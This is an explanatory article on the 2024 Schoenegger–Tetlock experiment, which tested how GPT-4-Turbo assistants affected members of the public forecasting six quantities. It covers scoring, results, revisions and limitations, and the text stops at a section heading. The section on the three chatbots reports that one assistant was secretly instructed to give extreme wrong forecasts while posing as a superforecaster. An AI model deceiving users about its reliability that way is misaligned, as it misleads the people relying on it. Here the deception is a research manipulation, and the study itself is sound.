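# The 2024 Schoenegger–Tetlock experiment on AI assistants and human forecasting

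## What the experiment asked and how it was run

In November 2023, 991 people forecast six numbers with access to a chatbot. Some had GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, while others had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast. The errors of people with GPT-4-Turbo were 24% to 28% smaller on average. The improvement was about as large for those whose GPT-4-Turbo had hidden instructions to forecast badly.

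Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, place the experiment in the study of judgmental forecasting, where people rather than statistical models estimate what will happen. They might estimate the chance that inflation passes some mark within a year, or the number of barrels in the US strategic oil reserve at the end of December. Two findings from that field shaped the design. The first is the wisdom of the crowd, the tendency of a median or average of many independent forecasts to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. The second is that some people forecast much better than others. Around 2011 the psychologist Philip Tetlock led a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, as *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* recounts. A small share of such volunteers forecast with exceptional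 accuracy across many questions. Tetlock called them superforecasters, and he and Dan Gardner described their habits of mind in the book *Superforecasting*.

The experiment tested a chatbot built on Tetlock's principles, and Tetlock is also one of the experiment's five authors. The others are Philipp Schoenegger of the London School of Economics (LSE), Peter Park of MIT, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Sean Trott of the University of California San Diego. Three of the five have ties to the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods and runs expert panels on subjects such as AI progress and nuclear risk. Tetlock is its chief scientist, according to the institute's *About FRI*. Karger's curriculum vitae lists him as its cofounder and research director, and as a superforecaster in 2015. Schoenegger worked there before he moved to London, according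 to LSE's *Dr Philipp Schoenegger*.

Schoenegger and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 12 February 2024, without Trott as a co-author, and a revision on 22 August. *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* published the final version in 2025.

### GPT-4 on its own

Two of the researchers had already run a simpler experiment in which a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in text, forecast alone. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered GPT-4 in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 human forecasters. They told the model to act as a superforecaster, gave it Metaculus's background text for each question, and recorded its probability forecasts on 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land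 a rover on the moon.

They scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. GPT-4 averaged 0.20 and the median of the human crowd 0.07. With only 23 questions, the gap between 0.20 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance (p = .23), so the result does not show that GPT-4 did better than answering 50% throughout. The gap between GPT-4 and the crowd is unlikely to be due to chance, because the crowd's median was closer to the outcome on 18 of the 23 questions.

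This result covers only one model in the summer of 2023, and it soon became dated. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, a 2024 paper Schoenegger also worked on, pooled the forecasts of 12 LLMs on 31 questions and found no statistically significant difference between them and the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. But in November 2023 the GPT-4 result was the starting point, and it left open whether a poor forecaster could still be a good assistant. Earlier systems gave people the output of statistical models or a database of past cases. With an LLM, a person could argue, ask for a missing fact, request an estimate, or offer one and ask what was wrong with it.

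Forecasting also suited the purpose because the answers could not have been in the LLM's training data, as they may be when an LLM passes an exam. In November, nobody, including the experimenters, knew the answer to a question about the end of December.

### Recruitment, prizes and questions

On 21 November 2023 the team recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. The team had calculated that it needed 1,148 for an 80% chance of detecting a conventionally small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Each participant received $5, and three chosen at random from the ten most accurate also received $100.

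A contest that pays only the winner rewards forecasts more extreme than people's real beliefs. Suppose a participant believes that an index will close near 100 and suspects that hundreds of others believe so too. Forecasting 100 wouldn't set her apart, while forecasting 130 would give her a small chance of being alone and right. Drawing lots among the top ten weakens the temptation to exaggerate, but some of it presumably remained, because finishing in the top ten out of a thousand is still hard.

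The team randomly assigned people to the superforecasting assistant, the noisy assistant or the control group in a ratio of 1.5 to 1 to 1, with the largest share going to the superforecasting assistant because it was the main treatment. It then excluded 161 people who had failed an attention check, had not opened the chatbot, or had opened it but gone no further. The team had preregistered these exclusions, meaning it fixed them publicly before seeing the data. The remaining 991 people were members of the general public rather than practised forecasters. Their average age was 43, and half were women.

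All of them answered the same six questions:

1. The closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, a US stock index, on 29 December 2023.
2. The number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea across the Mediterranean from 1 to 31 December 2023.
3. The hash rate of the Bitcoin network on 31 December 2023, in terahashes per second, as posted by blockchain.com. The hash rate measures the computing power at work on the network.
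4. The number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December 2023.
5. The number of AI papers appearing on the preprint server arXiv from 1 to 31 December 2023.
6. The price of one US dollar in Russian rubles at the close of 30 December 2023.

The questions concerned dates more than five weeks ahead, which was soon enough for the team to pay the prizes promptly. Participants typed their answers into a field that accepted any number, even one that was wrong by a factor of a million. A reasonable person could guess at least the order of magnitude for most of the questions, but few people could do so for the hash-rate question.

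### The three chatbots

The team gave every participant a link to a website made to look like ChatGPT, with a welcome message and a text box. Participants had to open it, keep it open and exchange at least one message, but could otherwise use it as much or as little as they liked. The chat stopped after 25 messages, an undisclosed limit meant to keep people from using the free GPT-4-Turbo for their own purposes.

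Two of the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released on 6 November, two weeks before the experiment. The model had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it could not supply recent figures such as the index's close the day before or the arrivals in October. It could help with base rates, meaning how often or at what level something has usually occurred in comparable past cases, and with ways of reasoning from them.

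To create the superforecasting assistant, the researchers instructed GPT-4-Turbo to behave as "a seasoned superforecaster". They told it to look for similar past events, start from their base rate, and adjust for the specifics of the case. It also had to present the best evidence on both sides and end with a best estimate and a range around it. The instructions included the "10 commandments" from Tetlock and Gardner's book, such as breaking a hard problem into manageable parts and balancing underconfidence against overconfidence. The researchers wanted a well-reasoned conversation about each question more than the most accurate possible number from the model.

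The noisy assistant's instructions had a similar structure but gave the opposite advice. Schoenegger and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to ignore base rates and other people's predictions, form an "extreme personal view", argue only for that view and admit no uncertainty. Every forecast had to include a number far from any historical trend. The model was also told to hide all this and to "try to convince people you are actually a superforecaster". In the first version of the paper, the researchers called this assistant "biased", which fits the instructions better than "noisy" because noise suggests errors that scatter in every direction, and they had asked for confident errors.

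The researchers put the six questions directly to each assistant to check that the two sets of instructions produced different forecasts. The superforecasting assistant came closer to the correct answer on all six. Its forecast of refugee arrivals was 20% too high, while the noisy assistant's was 471% too high.

People in the control group talked to DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker OpenAI model instructed to be a helpful assistant and "not provide forecasts at all". The researchers gave them a chatbot rather than none so that everyone would follow the same steps. Without a second website to open, people in the control group might have rushed the questions, and the GPT-4-Turbo groups would then have looked better just because they spent longer on the task. As a result, the control group differed from the others in both the strength of its model and whether the model would give a numerical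 forecast.

### The error score

The six answers are in different units, from rubles to terahashes, and some were wildly off. To make them comparable and keep a few absurd answers from distorting the results, the study calculates accuracy in four steps.

For each question *i*, take the absolute difference between the forecast *F* and the actual value *A*:

*D*ᵢ = |*F*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ|

Next, the researchers winsorised these errors at 5%, replacing the largest 5% with the value at the 95th percentile and the smallest 5% with the value at the 5th. (The paper describes "removing" these values, but its analysis of single answers has 5,946 observations, exactly six for each of 991 people, so none can have been dropped.) The researchers then divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question, which put answers in different units, such as rubles and terahashes, on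 a common scale. Finally, they capped the results at 3 standard deviations. A participant's overall error score is the average over the six questions, and lower is better.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the true value is 1,000, the two 5% cut-offs fall at errors of 20 and 800, and the control group's standard deviation is 200.

| Forecast | Absolute error | After 5% winsorising | Divided by 200 | Final error score |
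|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | 5 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,300 | 300 | 300 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 800 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Without the winsorising and the cap, the last forecast would score 4,995 and, in a group of 300 people, would raise the average by more than 16 by itself. With them, it counts as twice as bad as a forecast of 1,300. That is a sensible way to treat a typing error, but it also means that the score barely distinguishes a bad forecast from an absurd one. None of the six quantities can fall below zero, so a forecast can be too low by at most the true value but too high by any amount.

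The preregistered plan was to apply the 5% winsorising step only to the control group. In the revised paper, Schoenegger and colleagues disclose that they applied it to all three groups, because under the original rule outliers had too much influence on the averages, with groups differing "by up to three orders of magnitude on certain questions". The first version described the step as preregistered and mentioned no departure. The change is easy to defend, since the original rule would have limited extreme answers in one group but not in the other two. But the team made the change after seeing how the original rule affected the data, and it alters how much extreme answers count, so the main comparison is preregistered in outline but not in every detail.

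### The four hypotheses

The basic hypothesis was that a GPT-4-Turbo assistant would make individual forecasters more accurate. The authors expected forecasters with the superforecasting assistant to do best, those with the noisy assistant to come second, and the control group, which used DaVinci-003, to come last. They predicted this order even though they describe the noisy assistant as "at times, actively harmful". Forecasters with the noisy assistant did outperform the control group, as predicted, but the authors had not expected them to do about as well as those with the superforecasting assistant.

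The team also expected weaker forecasters to gain more than stronger ones. Studies of management consultants, customer-support agents, programmers and several other occupations had found that pattern with LLM help, although a study of radiologists had found that AI assistance did not improve diagnosis. To sort people by skill, the team had them answer three quick questions before the main six. These asked how likely it was that, before 31 December, US petrol would pass $4, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike somewhere in the world, and Mike Johnson would cease to be Speaker of the House. Participants gave their own probability and guessed the average that others would give. The team classed the half with the better combined ranking as higher-skill. This is a crude measure, because it relies on only three questions, one of them about a near certainty, and the team acknowledges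 that it cannot identify consistently excellent forecasters.

The researchers also predicted that the assistants would make the group forecast worse. The median of many forecasts is accurate largely because different people err in different directions. If hundreds of people consult the same chatbot and drift towards the same number, they err in the same direction and the median loses its advantage, even if each person's forecast has improved.

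The last hypothesis was that the assistants' effect depends on how hard a question is, and the researchers made no prediction about it. People might defer to the assistant on a hard question without checking its answer, which could help or hurt their forecasts, and they might not consult it on an easy one. A random tenth of the control group rated each question's difficulty on a five-point scale, and they rated the refugee and hash-rate questions the two hardest.

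## What happened to accuracy

In the revised paper, Schoenegger and colleagues report an average error score of 0.89 for the control group, 0.68 for the group with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 for the group with the noisy assistant. The headline percentages express the differences as shares of the control group's score:

(0.89 − 0.68) / 0.89 = 24%

(0.89 − 0.64) / 0.89 = 28%

The team then compared the groups in pairs, using a test that adjusts for making three comparisons. Each confidence interval is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

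| Comparison | Difference in error score | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting minus control | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.14 | < .001 |
| Noisy minus control | −0.25 | −0.32 to −0.17 | < .001 |
| Superforecasting minus noisy | +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.11 | .391 |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The third could easily be, so the experiment does not show that the noisy assistant was better. But the result counts against the team's prediction that the superforecasting assistant would do better, because the interval allows it an advantage of at most 0.03, less than 4% of the control group's error.

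The improvements over the control group are also well above the 0.2 standard deviations the team designed the study to detect. The confidence intervals imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so both assistants reduced errors by more than half a standard deviation. (The paper prints larger standard deviations beside the three averages, up to 0.66, but those match the spread of the six question averages rather than the spread between people.) Even so, the chatbot people were given and their forecasting skill together account for only 7% of the variation between them.

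All these intervals measure the uncertainty that comes from sampling participants. Another thousand people answering the same six questions would probably produce similar results, but six other questions might produce quite different ones, as the scores on single questions suggest.

### Results by question

| Question | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transport stock index | 0.89 | 0.66 | **0.41** |
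| 2. Refugee and migrant arrivals | 0.71 | **0.34** | 0.68 |
| 3. Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | **1.47** |
| 4. Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | **0.03** |
| 5. AI papers | 0.68 | **0.30** | 0.47 |
| 6. Dollar–ruble rate | 0.67 | **0.54** | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | **0.64** |

(Bold marks the lowest error in each row.)

Each assistant's group did best on three questions. The superforecasting group had about half the control group's error on refugee arrivals and less than half on AI papers, while the noisy group barely improved on the control group for refugee arrivals. The noisy group had less than half the control group's error on the stock index. Each assistant's group did worse than the control group on one question, the superforecasting group on the hash rate and the noisy group on the ruble. Both gaps are 0.11, which could easily arise by chance in groups of this size,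 so they are not good evidence that either assistant reduced accuracy.

The two assistants nearly tied overall because large differences on individual questions mostly cancelled out. The hash-rate question affected the average most because its errors were so large. It accounts for 37% of the control group's total error and 51% of the superforecasting group's, compared with an even share of 17%. The noisy group's small overall lead depends on its 0.63 lead on this question. Without the question, the superforecasting group is more accurate.

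On the flights question, the noisy group did better than the control group because it had almost no wildly wrong answers. The control group's error score averaged 0.39, with a standard deviation of 1.00. Since scores run from 0 to 3, those figures imply that roughly one person in eight scored near the maximum and nearly everyone else scored near zero, so most of the control group had little room to improve. The noisy group averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In an appendix, Schoenegger and colleagues note that fewer answers at the upper limit account for most of the noisy group's advantage over both other groups. A 28% lower average error therefore doesn't mean that a typical person's forecast was 28% closer to the truth.

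### Changes between the versions

The figures above come from the revision of August 2024. In the first version, posted that February, Schoenegger and colleagues reported average scores of 0.82, 0.63 and 0.60, and a headline improvement of 23% "across both types of assistants". Those averages work out to improvements of 23% for the superforecasting assistant and 27% for the noisy one. The revised headline figure, "between 24% and 28%", differs mostly because it reports the two effects separately.

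The scores rose because the team changed the scale. Dividing by the control group's standard deviation should give that group a standard deviation of 1 on every question, unless the later cap reduces it. In the first version, the figure ranged from 0.76 to 1.00; in the revision, it is 1.00 throughout. Dividing the first version's question averages by its control-group standard deviations gives the revised averages, within rounding. Scores changed most on the stock index question, where the control group's score rose from 0.67 to 0.89. The participants' forecasts appear to be the same in both versions, and the order of the groups is the same on every question.

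In the revision, Schoenegger and colleagues also renamed the "biased" assistant "noisy" and narrowed their conclusion. In the first abstract, they called an LLM assistant, "even a biased one", a helpful decision aid. In the revised abstract, they limited this claim to a comparison with a less powerful model that gives no specific forecasting advice, and added that the effects of outliers need further research. They kept the percentages, the new name and the added caution in the version published in 2025.

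### Did weaker forecasters gain more?

The team had expected the assistants to help weaker forecasters most but found no evidence that they did. However, the test relied on a poor sorting of forecasters by skill.

Half of the skill measure was the Brier score, averaged over the three preliminary questions. The earthquake happened, petrol stayed below $4 and Mike Johnson remained Speaker. Someone who had put these events at 90%, 20% and 10% would score

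[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)²] / 3 = 0.02

Someone who had answered 100%, 0% and 0% would have a perfect Brier score of 0. Such certainty leads to worse scores over many questions, because some events given a 0% chance happen, and each of those forecasts scores 1, the worst possible. But these three questions all turned out as most people would expect, so an overconfident forecaster could look skilled.

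The other half of the skill measure was how well people guessed the average answer of the other participants. A crowd's average is usually close to the truth, so a person who can predict it probably has a fair idea of the truth, and researchers can score the guess without waiting for the outcome. This half still relied on the same three questions. By comparison, Tetlock's forecasting project selected its superforecasters by their rank after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). Shorter tests can work if they are well designed. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute built a one-hour test that accounts for 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The six main questions in the chatbot experiment came from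 an early question set for that test, but the skill measure was a much shorter, related test.

To test whether skill changed the assistants' effect, the team fitted this equation to the participants' error scores:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T*₁ + β₂*T*₂ + β₃*S* + β₄(*T*₁ × *S*) + β₅(*T*₂ × *S*) + ε

*Y* is a person's average error score. *T*₁ is 1 for people with the superforecasting assistant and 0 for everyone else, *T*₂ is defined the same way for the noisy assistant, and *S* is 1 for people in the higher-skill half. ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. The interaction coefficients, β₄ and β₅, measure how much the assistants' effect differs between the two halves. If weaker forecasters gained more, both would be positive, because a higher score means a larger error.

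In the revision, both estimates were almost zero, at 0.004 (p = .951) and 0.001 (p = .985). The estimate for skill itself, β₃, was −0.06, which could also be chance (p = .232). The people the team had classed as better forecasters were therefore not reliably better at the main task. If the two halves hardly differed in skill, the assistants would have affected them about equally, even if assistants do affect skilled and unskilled forecasters differently.

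The estimates are also less precise than they look. Each interaction has a standard error of 0.06, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.12. The data are consistent with weaker forecasters gaining 0.27 from the superforecasting assistant and stronger ones 0.15, nearly a twofold difference. The experiment had enough participants for its main comparison but far too few to compare the gains of weaker and stronger forecasters. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that an interaction typically has twice the standard error of a main effect. If it is also half as large, which is a reasonable guess, a study needs 16 times as many people to detect it equally well.

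In the first version, the higher-skill half did better on the main questions (β₃ = −0.10, p = .025), and the interactions were 0.09 (p = .103) and 0.05 (p = .383). Neither interaction is statistically significant, but both are in the direction the team had predicted. Taken at face value, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 0.24 for weaker forecasters and 0.15 for stronger ones. The change of scale is too small to explain the disappearance of that gap, so the team probably also changed how it sorted people into the two halves, although the revised paper mentions no such change. Because the result changed this much between two analyses of the same answers, it is little evidence for or against the view that AI mostly helps the less skilled, although Schoenegger and colleagues count it as evidence against.

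### The forecasts of the crowd

The team predicted that a shared chatbot would make the group forecast worse. To test this, it took the median for each of the six questions in each group, then averaged each group's six medians. It estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling its participants 10,000 times and repeating the calculation each time.

| Group | Average of the six medians | 95% confidence interval |
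|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.55 | 0.52 to 0.58 |
| Superforecasting | 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Noisy | 0.41 | 0.40 to 0.46 |

Neither assistant reduced the crowd's accuracy on this measure. The superforecasting group was about as accurate as the control group, and the noisy group was clearly more accurate than both, which nobody had predicted. This result also depends on the hash-rate question.

There is a more basic difficulty, which is that "median" could refer to two different things here. One is the error of the median forecast: line up everyone's forecasts, take the middle one and see how far it is from the truth. That is the crowd's error. The other is the median of the individual errors, which is the error of a typical person. Suppose the true value is 100 and two groups of five people make these forecasts:

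| Group | Forecasts | Median of the individual errors | Error of the median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70, 80, 105, 120, 130 | 20 | 5 |
| Same chatbot | 118, 119, 120, 121, 122 | 20 | 20 |

A typical member of either group is off by 20. In the independent group, the low and high forecasts offset each other, so the crowd is off by 5. In the second group, everyone errs in the same direction, so the crowd does no better than its members. The team was looking for this harm but could not detect it from the median of individual errors.

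The paper's description fits either calculation. Schoenegger and colleagues write that they looked at "the median forecasts for each question", which suggests they measured the crowd's error. But they also write that they calculated "medians for each dependent variable", and in their other analyses the dependent variable is the individual error score. If they took the median of those scores, the test did not measure the crowd's accuracy. The medians are lower than the average scores of 0.89, 0.68 and 0.64, but this doesn't show that they are the crowd's errors, because a median of individual scores would also ignore the few huge errors that push up an average.

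Neither version of the paper reports how widely the forecasts were spread in each group, which would have directly shown whether the assistants made them more alike. The researchers describe themselves as "largely agnostic" about the effect on the crowd, yet they also reject the worry that assistants consistently make its forecasts worse. The agnostic position is easier to defend. In the first version, they also concluded that a trader might profit from an assistant while the market as a whole gained less from it, but they dropped this from the revision.

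### Hard and easy questions

Finally, the team compared the two questions participants rated hardest, about refugees and the hash rate, with the other four. The averages below come from the scores for each question.

| | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four easier questions | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Two harder questions | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

The superforecasting assistant reduced errors by about 0.25 on the easier questions and 0.13 on the harder ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .067, or .163 after the preregistered correction for testing several hypotheses). The noisy assistant reduced errors by about 0.24 and 0.28, and that difference was not significant either (p = .500). The first version's results were similar.

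Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that an LLM may help about equally regardless of a question's difficulty. Two hard questions are too few to support that, especially since they gave opposite results. The superforecasting group did far better than the control group on refugees and slightly worse on the hash rate, so its average for "hard questions" describes neither. The p-values don't account for this problem because the statistical model adjusts for differences in forecasting skill between people but treats the six questions as fixed. The 5,946 answers therefore make the comparison look much better supported than it can be with only two hard questions.

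## Why an assistant built to be wrong seemed to help

People with the noisy assistant forecast about as accurately as people with the superforecasting assistant, although the noisy assistant was a much worse forecaster. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked the assistants directly, the forecasts differed from the actual values as follows:

| Question | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
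|---|---|---|
| 1. Transport stock index | −6% | +13% |
| 2. Refugee and migrant arrivals | +20% | +471% |
| 3. Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% |
| 4. Commercial flights | −4% | +46% |
| 5. AI papers | −55% | +322% |
| 6. Dollar–ruble rate | −15% | +70% |

The noisy assistant was further from the truth on every question, narrowly on the hash rate and by a factor of more than 20 on refugee arrivals, and its forecasts were always too high. Participants did not all see these exact figures, because the team ran GPT-4-Turbo at a setting that varies its answers from one chat to the next. Still, if people had copied the number they got, the noisy group should have done worse on all or nearly all questions, but it did better on three.

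### Deliberation or a plausible number

Schoenegger and colleagues infer that the benefit came partly from something other than the quality of the model's predictions. They suggest that people gain from a back-and-forth with a capable model that makes forecasts and quantifies its uncertainty, partly because the exchange makes them deliberate. If so, even a model that forecasts badly can help, because someone who reads a confident case for an implausible figure may look for the flaw in it and arrive at a better figure.

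Part of this explanation doesn't fit the noisy assistant well. Its instructions barred it from expressing any doubt, so its users probably saw little of the quantified uncertainty that is supposed to help.

A simpler explanation is that the assistant's forecasts kept participants from giving absurd answers, without making them think harder. Many participants probably had no idea how large some of the six quantities were, so a figure of roughly the right size would help them even if it was 50% too high. The control group's chatbot was instructed not to give forecasts, so its users had less protection from absurd answers.

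An invented example with ten participants shows how this could lower the average error. Without a figure to work from, nine of them have an error score of 0.1 and one has a score of 3, the maximum, so the average is 0.39. If all ten instead receive the same mediocre figure and each scores 0.3, the average falls to 0.30, an improvement of 23%, even though the error has tripled for nine of the ten.

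Something like this happened in the noisy group, since most of its advantage came from having fewer answers at the upper limit of the error score. The way the score is scaled strengthens the effect. On the flights question, a minority of extreme answers in the control group stretched the scale so far that a forecast 46% too high probably scores close to zero. That would explain how the noisy group averaged 0.03 on flights even though its assistant was so far off.

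The table of direct forecasts supports the same conclusion. The noisy group beat the superforecasting group on the three questions where the noisy assistant's own error was smallest, which were the stock index (13%), flights (46%) and the hash rate (57%). It lost on the ruble (70%), AI papers (322%) and refugees (471%). If deliberation alone explained the benefit, the size of the assistant's error should not matter much. With only six questions, though, a split this clean would occur by chance one time in 20.

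The two explanations can also both be true. A person who talks a question through may notice that her first guess was absurd, in which case deliberation would prevent the wild answer. Comparing the number the assistant gave in each chat with the number the participant then entered could settle how much each explanation contributes. In the first version of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues say they looked at the chat logs and found that both assistants gave forecasts and discussed them as intended, but they report no such comparison in either version.

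### The hash-rate question

The Bitcoin question did the most to close the gap between the two assistants. The computers that maintain the Bitcoin network compete to solve a numerical puzzle by making enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes. A terahash is a trillion hashes. Nobody can count them directly, so blockchain.com estimates the rate from how many blocks of transactions the network completes and how hard the puzzle currently is, according to its page *Total Hash Rate (TH/s)*. The daily estimate varies by chance even when the computing power stays the same.

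In December 2023 the network averaged 507 exahashes per second, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Tops $1.5 Billion, the Highest in Two Years* (2023). An exahash is a million terahashes, so a good answer to the question was around 500,000,000.

Both assistants' forecasts were of the right order of magnitude. If the outcome was close to the monthly average, the superforecasting assistant's direct forecast was about 260 million and the noisy assistant's was about 800 million. The lower figure is near the 250 million that, according to TheEnergyMag, the network had reached at the end of 2022 before doubling within a year. A model that starts from the base rate and has no data after April 2023 could easily produce a forecast close to that.

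Most people in the superforecasting group still entered numbers that were far too small, as did most of the control group. The noisy group's median forecast was about 100,000 times as large. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect some participants confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. They found that people in the noisy group were less than half as likely to enter a number that could have been a price in dollars.

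Confusing the hash rate with Bitcoin's price probably doesn't fully explain the low forecasts. The price averaged above $42,000 that December, and 42,000 would be about 12,000 times too low as a hash rate. If the noisy group's median was in the hundreds of millions, the other medians, five orders of magnitude lower, were in the thousands, well below the price. Some people may have just guessed, and others may have used the wrong unit. Someone who learned that the network runs at "500 exahashes" and typed 500 would have been too low by a factor of a million.

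The published medians show how differently the groups answered. The team averaged the medians both with and without the hash rate, so the difference between the two totals gives the median score on that question alone:

Control: 6 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.15 = 2.55

Superforecasting: 6 × 0.52 − 5 × 0.11 = 2.57

Noisy: 6 × 0.41 − 5 × 0.28 = 1.06

Allowing for rounding, the control and superforecasting groups have the same median score because the typical forecast in both was so far below the truth that it scored about the same as a forecast of zero. If the truth is 500 million, forecasts of 5,000 and 50,000 both miss by almost exactly 500 million, so both score about 2.56. A score of 1.06 corresponds to missing by about 40%.

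On the same scale, the superforecasting assistant's direct forecast would have scored about 1.25, far better than the 2.10 its users averaged and better than the noisy group's 1.47. The assistant could have given its users a useful number, but most of them entered nothing close to it. The simple explanation is therefore incomplete, because a plausible number helps only if people receive it in a usable form and adopt it. The noisy assistant's instructions required a number in every forecast and a one-sided argument for it, which may have made the number harder to miss. The superforecasting assistant may more often have discussed the question at length or answered in exahashes. Schoenegger and colleagues write that they "remain unsure" of the mechanism.

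### The results without the hash rate

After seeing this pattern, the team repeated its analysis on the other five questions.

| | Control | Superforecasting | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error score | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Improvement over control | – | 41% | 29% |
| Average of the medians | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 95% confidence interval for the medians | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.27 to 0.31 |

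Both assistants still reduce the average error. The superforecasting assistant now does better than the noisy one by 0.08 (p = .024, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.15), which is the order the team predicted before the experiment. In the first version, which used a slightly different scale for the scores, the improvements were 43% and 28%, and the evidence for a gap between the assistants appeared stronger (p = .006).

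The noisy assistant made extreme answers less extreme and ordinary ones worse. The medians are the best evidence of this. Compared with the control group, the assistant's users had a lower average error but a much higher median, like the ten invented participants. The centre of the noisy group was further from the truth than that of the control group, whether the medians describe typical people or the crowd's middle forecast.

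Much of the superforecasting assistant's benefit also came from preventing large errors. Its users' average error was 0.27 lower than the control group's, while their median error was only 0.04 lower. But 0.04 is about a quarter of the control group's median of 0.15, so this assistant seems to have improved ordinary forecasts as well.

With the hash rate question excluded, the assistants' effect still didn't depend on participants' measured skill, but the comparison of hard and easy questions changed. The noisy assistant now helped significantly less on hard questions (p = .004), while the superforecasting assistant appeared to help more, though not significantly (p = .055; in the first version, p = .020). But refugee arrivals are the only hard question left, so the noisy assistant's result only reflects how little it helped with that question, where it overestimated arrivals almost sixfold.

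There are good reasons to take the five-question results seriously. Participants had rated the hash rate question one of the two hardest, its unit is obscure, and the answers show that many people misunderstood it. When the team left out each of the other questions in turn, the pattern of medians stayed largely the same. Schoenegger and colleagues call the analysis without the hash rate a plausible way to understand their data and report its result in the abstract. They also list the exclusion among the paper's limitations, because they cannot tell whether the question is an outlier or whether the effect would recur elsewhere. The conclusion that the two sets of instructions differ in value depends on this exclusion.

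The team chose the exclusion after seeing the data, however, and could have dropped any of six questions. The p-value of .024 is corrected for comparing three groups but not for that choice. Multiplying it by six, a cautious correction, gives .14. The averages for each question also show that the ranking depends on which one is dropped. Without the stock index, the two assistants tie at 0.69. Without refugee arrivals, the noisy assistant leads by 0.12, a larger margin than the superforecasting assistant has without the hash rate. Nobody has proposed dropping refugee arrivals, and there is no comparable reason to, but an ordering that reverses with the choice of question is a weak basis for ranking the assistants.

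Confusion also may not be a good reason to discard a question. People who ask an assistant for help often misunderstand the problem, and part of the assistant's job is to clear that up. The noisy group gave far more sensible answers about the hash rate, probably because of its assistant. Leaving the question out removes that benefit from the data, along with the other assistant's failure to provide it.

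### The missing groups

The firmest result is that both assistants beat the control group, but even this is hard to interpret because the control group's chatbot differed from both assistants in two ways.

| | Told not to forecast | Free to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci-003 | Control group | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Not tested | Both assistants |

The experiment cannot show whether people benefited from discussion with a stronger model or just from seeing a number. Schoenegger and colleagues had leaned towards the model's reasoning ability, whatever its instructions, in the first version, but they acknowledge in the revision that their result combines this ability with the model's tendency to reason in numbers. If people with a GPT-4-Turbo that refused to forecast had done as well as the others, the benefit would have come from the discussion. Equally good results with a DaVinci-003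 that gave forecasts would have meant that almost any number was enough. A group that received only last year's figures, with no chatbot, would have been a cheap way to test whether a sense of scale is sufficient.

The experiment also had no group that used GPT-4-Turbo without special instructions, so it cannot show what Tetlock's principles added to the ordinary model. They may have added little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that no prompt reliably changed accuracy after correction for the number of prompts tried. The prompts included one that told the model to begin with the base rate and another, written by a superforecaster, that looked slightly harmful before the correction. Those tests measured models forecasting alone, so an assistant's instructions could still affect how well it explains things to a person.

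The most important group missing from the experiment is people forecasting without a chatbot. In the first version of the paper, Schoenegger and colleagues claimed that adding a person raised the LLM's poor performance to a level "significantly higher than the human forecaster would have by themselves". The experiment had not measured how people forecast by themselves, and the claim does not appear in the revised paper.

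The team gave the control group a chatbot partly to keep participants from rushing. In the revision, they give a second reason, which is that DaVinci-003 was about as capable as free chatbots, so it should have given people no real advantage over working unaided beyond making them engage with the questions.

But this is an assumption, and the experiment had no group without a chatbot to test it. The improvements of 24% and 28% would overstate the benefit of having an assistant if the weak chatbot, which declined to forecast, distracted people or gave them wrong background facts, and understate it if the chatbot helped a little. In its limitations, the team concedes that its data cannot rule out that LLM assistants make people less accurate than they would be with no LLM, though it thinks this is unlikely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which searched for signs of LLM influence in Metaculus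 forecasts without random assignment, describes an experiment that gives AI help to some forecasters and none to others as stronger evidence.

### New people and new questions

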